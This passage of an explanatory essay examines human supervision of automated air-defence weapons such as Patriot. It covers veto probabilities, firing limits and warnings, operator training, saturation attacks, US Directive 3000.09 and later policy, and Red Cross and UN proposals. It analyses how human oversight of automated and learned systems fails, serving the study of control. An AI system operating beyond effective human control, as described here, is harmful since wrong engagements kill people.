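| Good | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 50% | 1% | 4 |

Even the operators with good mental models let half of the errors through. Better understanding can't raise the share of errors they stop above the chance that they have enough time, which is 70% in the last row. It also can't supply information that isn't on the display.

### Safeguards and what they improve

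Limits on where, when and at what a weapon may fire work mainly by preventing wrong engagements, so they help even when the operator notices nothing. Suppose such limits halve the number of wrong engagements from 50 to 25 in 10,000. Operators who stop 24% of wrong engagements would then let 19 go ahead instead of 38. Without the limits, they would have to stop 62% to get the same result. Because the limits leave fewer errors to find, the operators would appear to perform worse, with about 33 needless vetoes for each error stopped.

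Limits on area and time are the easiest for an operator to understand, since a weapon can check them with a clock and a position. An area limit still depends on the position being right, which the officers of the Royal Majesty could not have guaranteed. Limits on target type are weaker, because the weapon has to identify the target before it can apply them. The Army manual that Brookings cites allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". Crews may use automatic mode against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. This rule can protect an aircraft only if the system identifies it as an aircraft, so it would not necessarily have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18, because Patriot reported a missile in both cases.

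Visible warnings of degraded or unfamiliar inputs make operators more likely to notice wrong engagements. Suppose 50 of 10,000 engagements are wrong, and a warning comes on for 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. It would come on about 540 times, and 45 of those engagements would be wrong. An operator who checked only the engagements with warnings would find an error about once in 12 checks, rather than once in 200 if they checked every engagement. But operators may learn to ignore the warnings, because about 11 of every 12 would be false.

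The best warnings name a cause that the operator can understand and check. "No IFF replies received for ten minutes" would have been more useful on Gettysburg than a lower confidence score for each track. A radar classifier could warn that it had no training images from the current angle, as Shaya proposes. Warnings like these cover only the conditions that engineers thought to monitor, and a network can be wrong about an input that passes every check.

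A safe default state gives the operator more time. If a drone circles or turns back when it loses its radio link, for example, the operator doesn't have to reach a stop button before the link fails. The naval analyst Larry Lewis, whom Brookings quotes, recommends "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed system moves closer to identify a possible threat instead of firing quickly in self-defence. The military might lose the machine, but it would be less likely to kill the wrong people.

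This works well for a drone looking for a target, but not for a battery protecting a city. If the battery holds fire by default, a missile may get through, and if it fires by default, it may hit a friendly aircraft. Designers can make the choice less drastic by letting the operator delay a launch for a few seconds without cancelling it, which might have saved the Tornado.

Practice with surprising cases helps operators notice problems and decide what to do, and it may help them respond in time if it makes the right response more familiar. Operators are unlikely to get this practice from real engagements. At an error rate of one in 200, a person who watched 11 engagements, the number US Patriot units carried out in the 2003 campaign, would have about a 95% chance of seeing no errors.

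Instructors can make errors much more common in a simulator, but someone who has trained on a system that is wrong one time in five may expect the real one to be wrong as often and veto too many correct engagements. Training therefore has to include long runs in which the system is right, and trainees need to know how the simulated error rate differs from the real one. Hawley also doubts how well simulators can reproduce extreme situations, where operators most need to intervene skilfully.

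### Hawley's requirements for prudent use

Hawley does not oppose highly automated air defence. He sets out three requirements for using it prudently:

- Users have to accept that the system can be wrong. Crews should build trust gradually from experience, and learn in which situations the system deserves it.
- Users need a high level of expertise. They acquire it over time, through hands-on training with "tough cases" that stretch their skill and their understanding of the system.
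- The military has to change how it develops automated systems. In the usual process, officials fix detailed requirements at the start, then move on to development, testing and deployment, with little opportunity to go back.

Crews must match their trust to the situation, which is harder with a learned component because the conditions under which it makes errors may be hard to describe and may change. The development process that Hawley criticises is also particularly unsuitable for learned components, because users may discover important errors only after deployment. Developers must then be able to change both the component and the crews' training.

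Hawley warns that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. In the veto calculation, if the crew's chance of noticing an error is close to zero, so is their chance of stopping it, however much time they have. An observer would still see two soldiers at their consoles with a working abort button. Hawley writes that US air-defence systems had been required for about 20 years to have "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. Officials would say that a system met the requirement even if it had little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

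He goes further and says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this work, since people are so bad at staying vigilant and at stepping in suddenly. He calls the demand for reliable supervision of a complex automated system unreasonable in many respects. This is an expert's judgement based on more than 35 years of working with one weapon rather than on a controlled experiment. The battery south of Karbala did hold its fire, which suggests that crews can sometimes supervise Patriot well, at least when they have more time.

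Hawley thinks organisations matter as much as individual crews. He cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as "high-reliability organizations". These perform well in complex and unpredictable conditions because their members stay wary and look for small errors before they grow. In his view, Army Patriot units had not reached that standard by 2017. It is difficult to reach, partly because people struggle to stay wary for long. Some of these organisations also had to develop cultures that put them at odds with their parent institutions.

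### When a veto does more harm than good

A battery under saturation attack faces more missiles than its operators can handle one by one. Hawley considers a high level of automation clearly necessary against such an attack, and warns against operators who trust the system too little to let it work. Suppose 20 missiles arrive within two minutes and an operator needs 15 seconds to approve each engagement. The operator can approve eight, and the battery never fires at the other 12. In automatic mode, it could engage all 20 if it had enough interceptors. If one in 200 engagements were wrong, it would make 0.1 wrong engagements on average.

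This is a strong argument for automatic fire, but the share of mistaken engagements depends on the air traffic. It was far higher than one in 200 in 2003, when the skies were crowded. Commanders therefore have to know what is in the air before they choose automatic mode, and they have to return to semi-automatic mode when the attack is over.

Needless vetoes can also kill people, because they let real threats through. In the earlier example, operators made about 17 needless vetoes for each error they stopped, so supervision does more good than harm only if a wrong engagement is more than 17 times as bad as a needless veto. With the same veto rates, supervision would easily meet this condition if the battery were defending an empty stretch of desert under a sky full of airliners, but it might not if each incoming missile carried a large warhead towards a city.

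The calculation assumes that a veto is final. If the operator can reverse it, or the battery has time for a second shot, a needless veto does much less harm, and more cautious supervision makes sense. This is also a reason to detect missiles early and to let operators ask for another look. Taking away the crew's authority to fire, as the Air Force did in 2003, is a much cruder precaution.

### What US policy requires

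The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, and one of its aims is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The Directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt for more input.

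These requirements would help with many mode errors. Feedback on status, for instance, should show a Patriot officer whether a battery is in automatic mode. They help less with a learned component, because its status can be normal while it misidentifies a target. A display could satisfy the Directive without showing the operator that an input was unlike the training data. The Directive also doesn't set a minimum time for operators to intervene or specify what share of errors they must be able to stop.

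New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Directive exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend occupied bases or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. The exemption has a practical reason, since such defences are often useless without automatic fire. But operators have the least chance of noticing and stopping an error during these attacks, so the supervision that helps a system qualify for the exemption may provide little protection.

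Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 policy, called the 2023 text its first major update. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the update an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and noted that it did not radically change the earlier policy.

Another revision may already have replaced it. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

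The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. For a weapon, corrective action based on outcomes may come too late, because a wrong engagement can destroy an aircraft. The definition does not require operators to be able to predict what the system will do, although the memorandum separately requires training on the capabilities and limitations of current AI.

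Congress may add more specific rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. It would also require the weapon to give operators adequate monitoring data and to record the data and logic it used to select targets. Recording the data is straightforward, but a neural network has no written logic to record. Engineers could instead save the network's inputs, outputs and exact version, then rerun it to study an error.

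The draft's most useful provision for supervision may be a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of vetoes and near misses could help replace invented probabilities such as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 with measured ones. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to check that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

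Following existing guidance also takes staff. A 2021 Pentagon memo encourages real-time monitoring of AI systems, but the division that helps teach the department's guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ.

### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of countries and campaign groups want international rules on autonomous weapons or a ban on them. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called for a new treaty. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as the use of autonomous weapons to target people.

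For other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross recommends limits on what types of target they can attack, how long, where and on what scale they operate, and in what situations forces use them. It also wants effective human supervision, so that people can intervene and switch the weapon off in time. The limits would reduce the number of wrong engagements, and the supervision rules are meant to ensure that a veto can work.

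How the ban on unpredictable weapons applies to learned components would depend on what "sufficiently" means. Testing might show that a classifier is wrong once in 200 cases without showing which cases it will get wrong. A manufacturer could argue that the weapon's effects are predictable because the error rate is known. But an operator deciding about a particular track needs to predict whether the classifier is right about that track, and in that sense it could be quite unpredictable. Knowing the overall error rate might be enough for a weapon confined to an empty area of sea, where any error would do little harm. Relying on that rate would be much harder to defend in airspace that civil airliners also use.

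States have been discussing autonomous weapons in a UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group's chair has been revising a draft called the "rolling text". The May 2025 version describes these weapons as ones that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. It calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, through measures that include limits on targets, duration, area and scale. These limits resemble the Red Cross's recommendations. The draft leaves open whether the result will be a binding treaty.

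In a September 2025 joint statement cited by The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states told the group they were ready to begin negotiations on the basis of the draft. The group decides by consensus, so a few states can still prevent an agreement.

National standards use similarly flexible words. The Cove compares the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's defence against incoming missiles and a drone searching a town need different kinds of supervision. But a government could meet any of these standards on paper with a crew that would stop 10% of errors or one that would stop half. To tell these crews apart, testers would have to put operators through realistic engagements with unannounced errors and record how many errors they noticed,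 how many they stopped in time, and how many correct engagements they vetoed.
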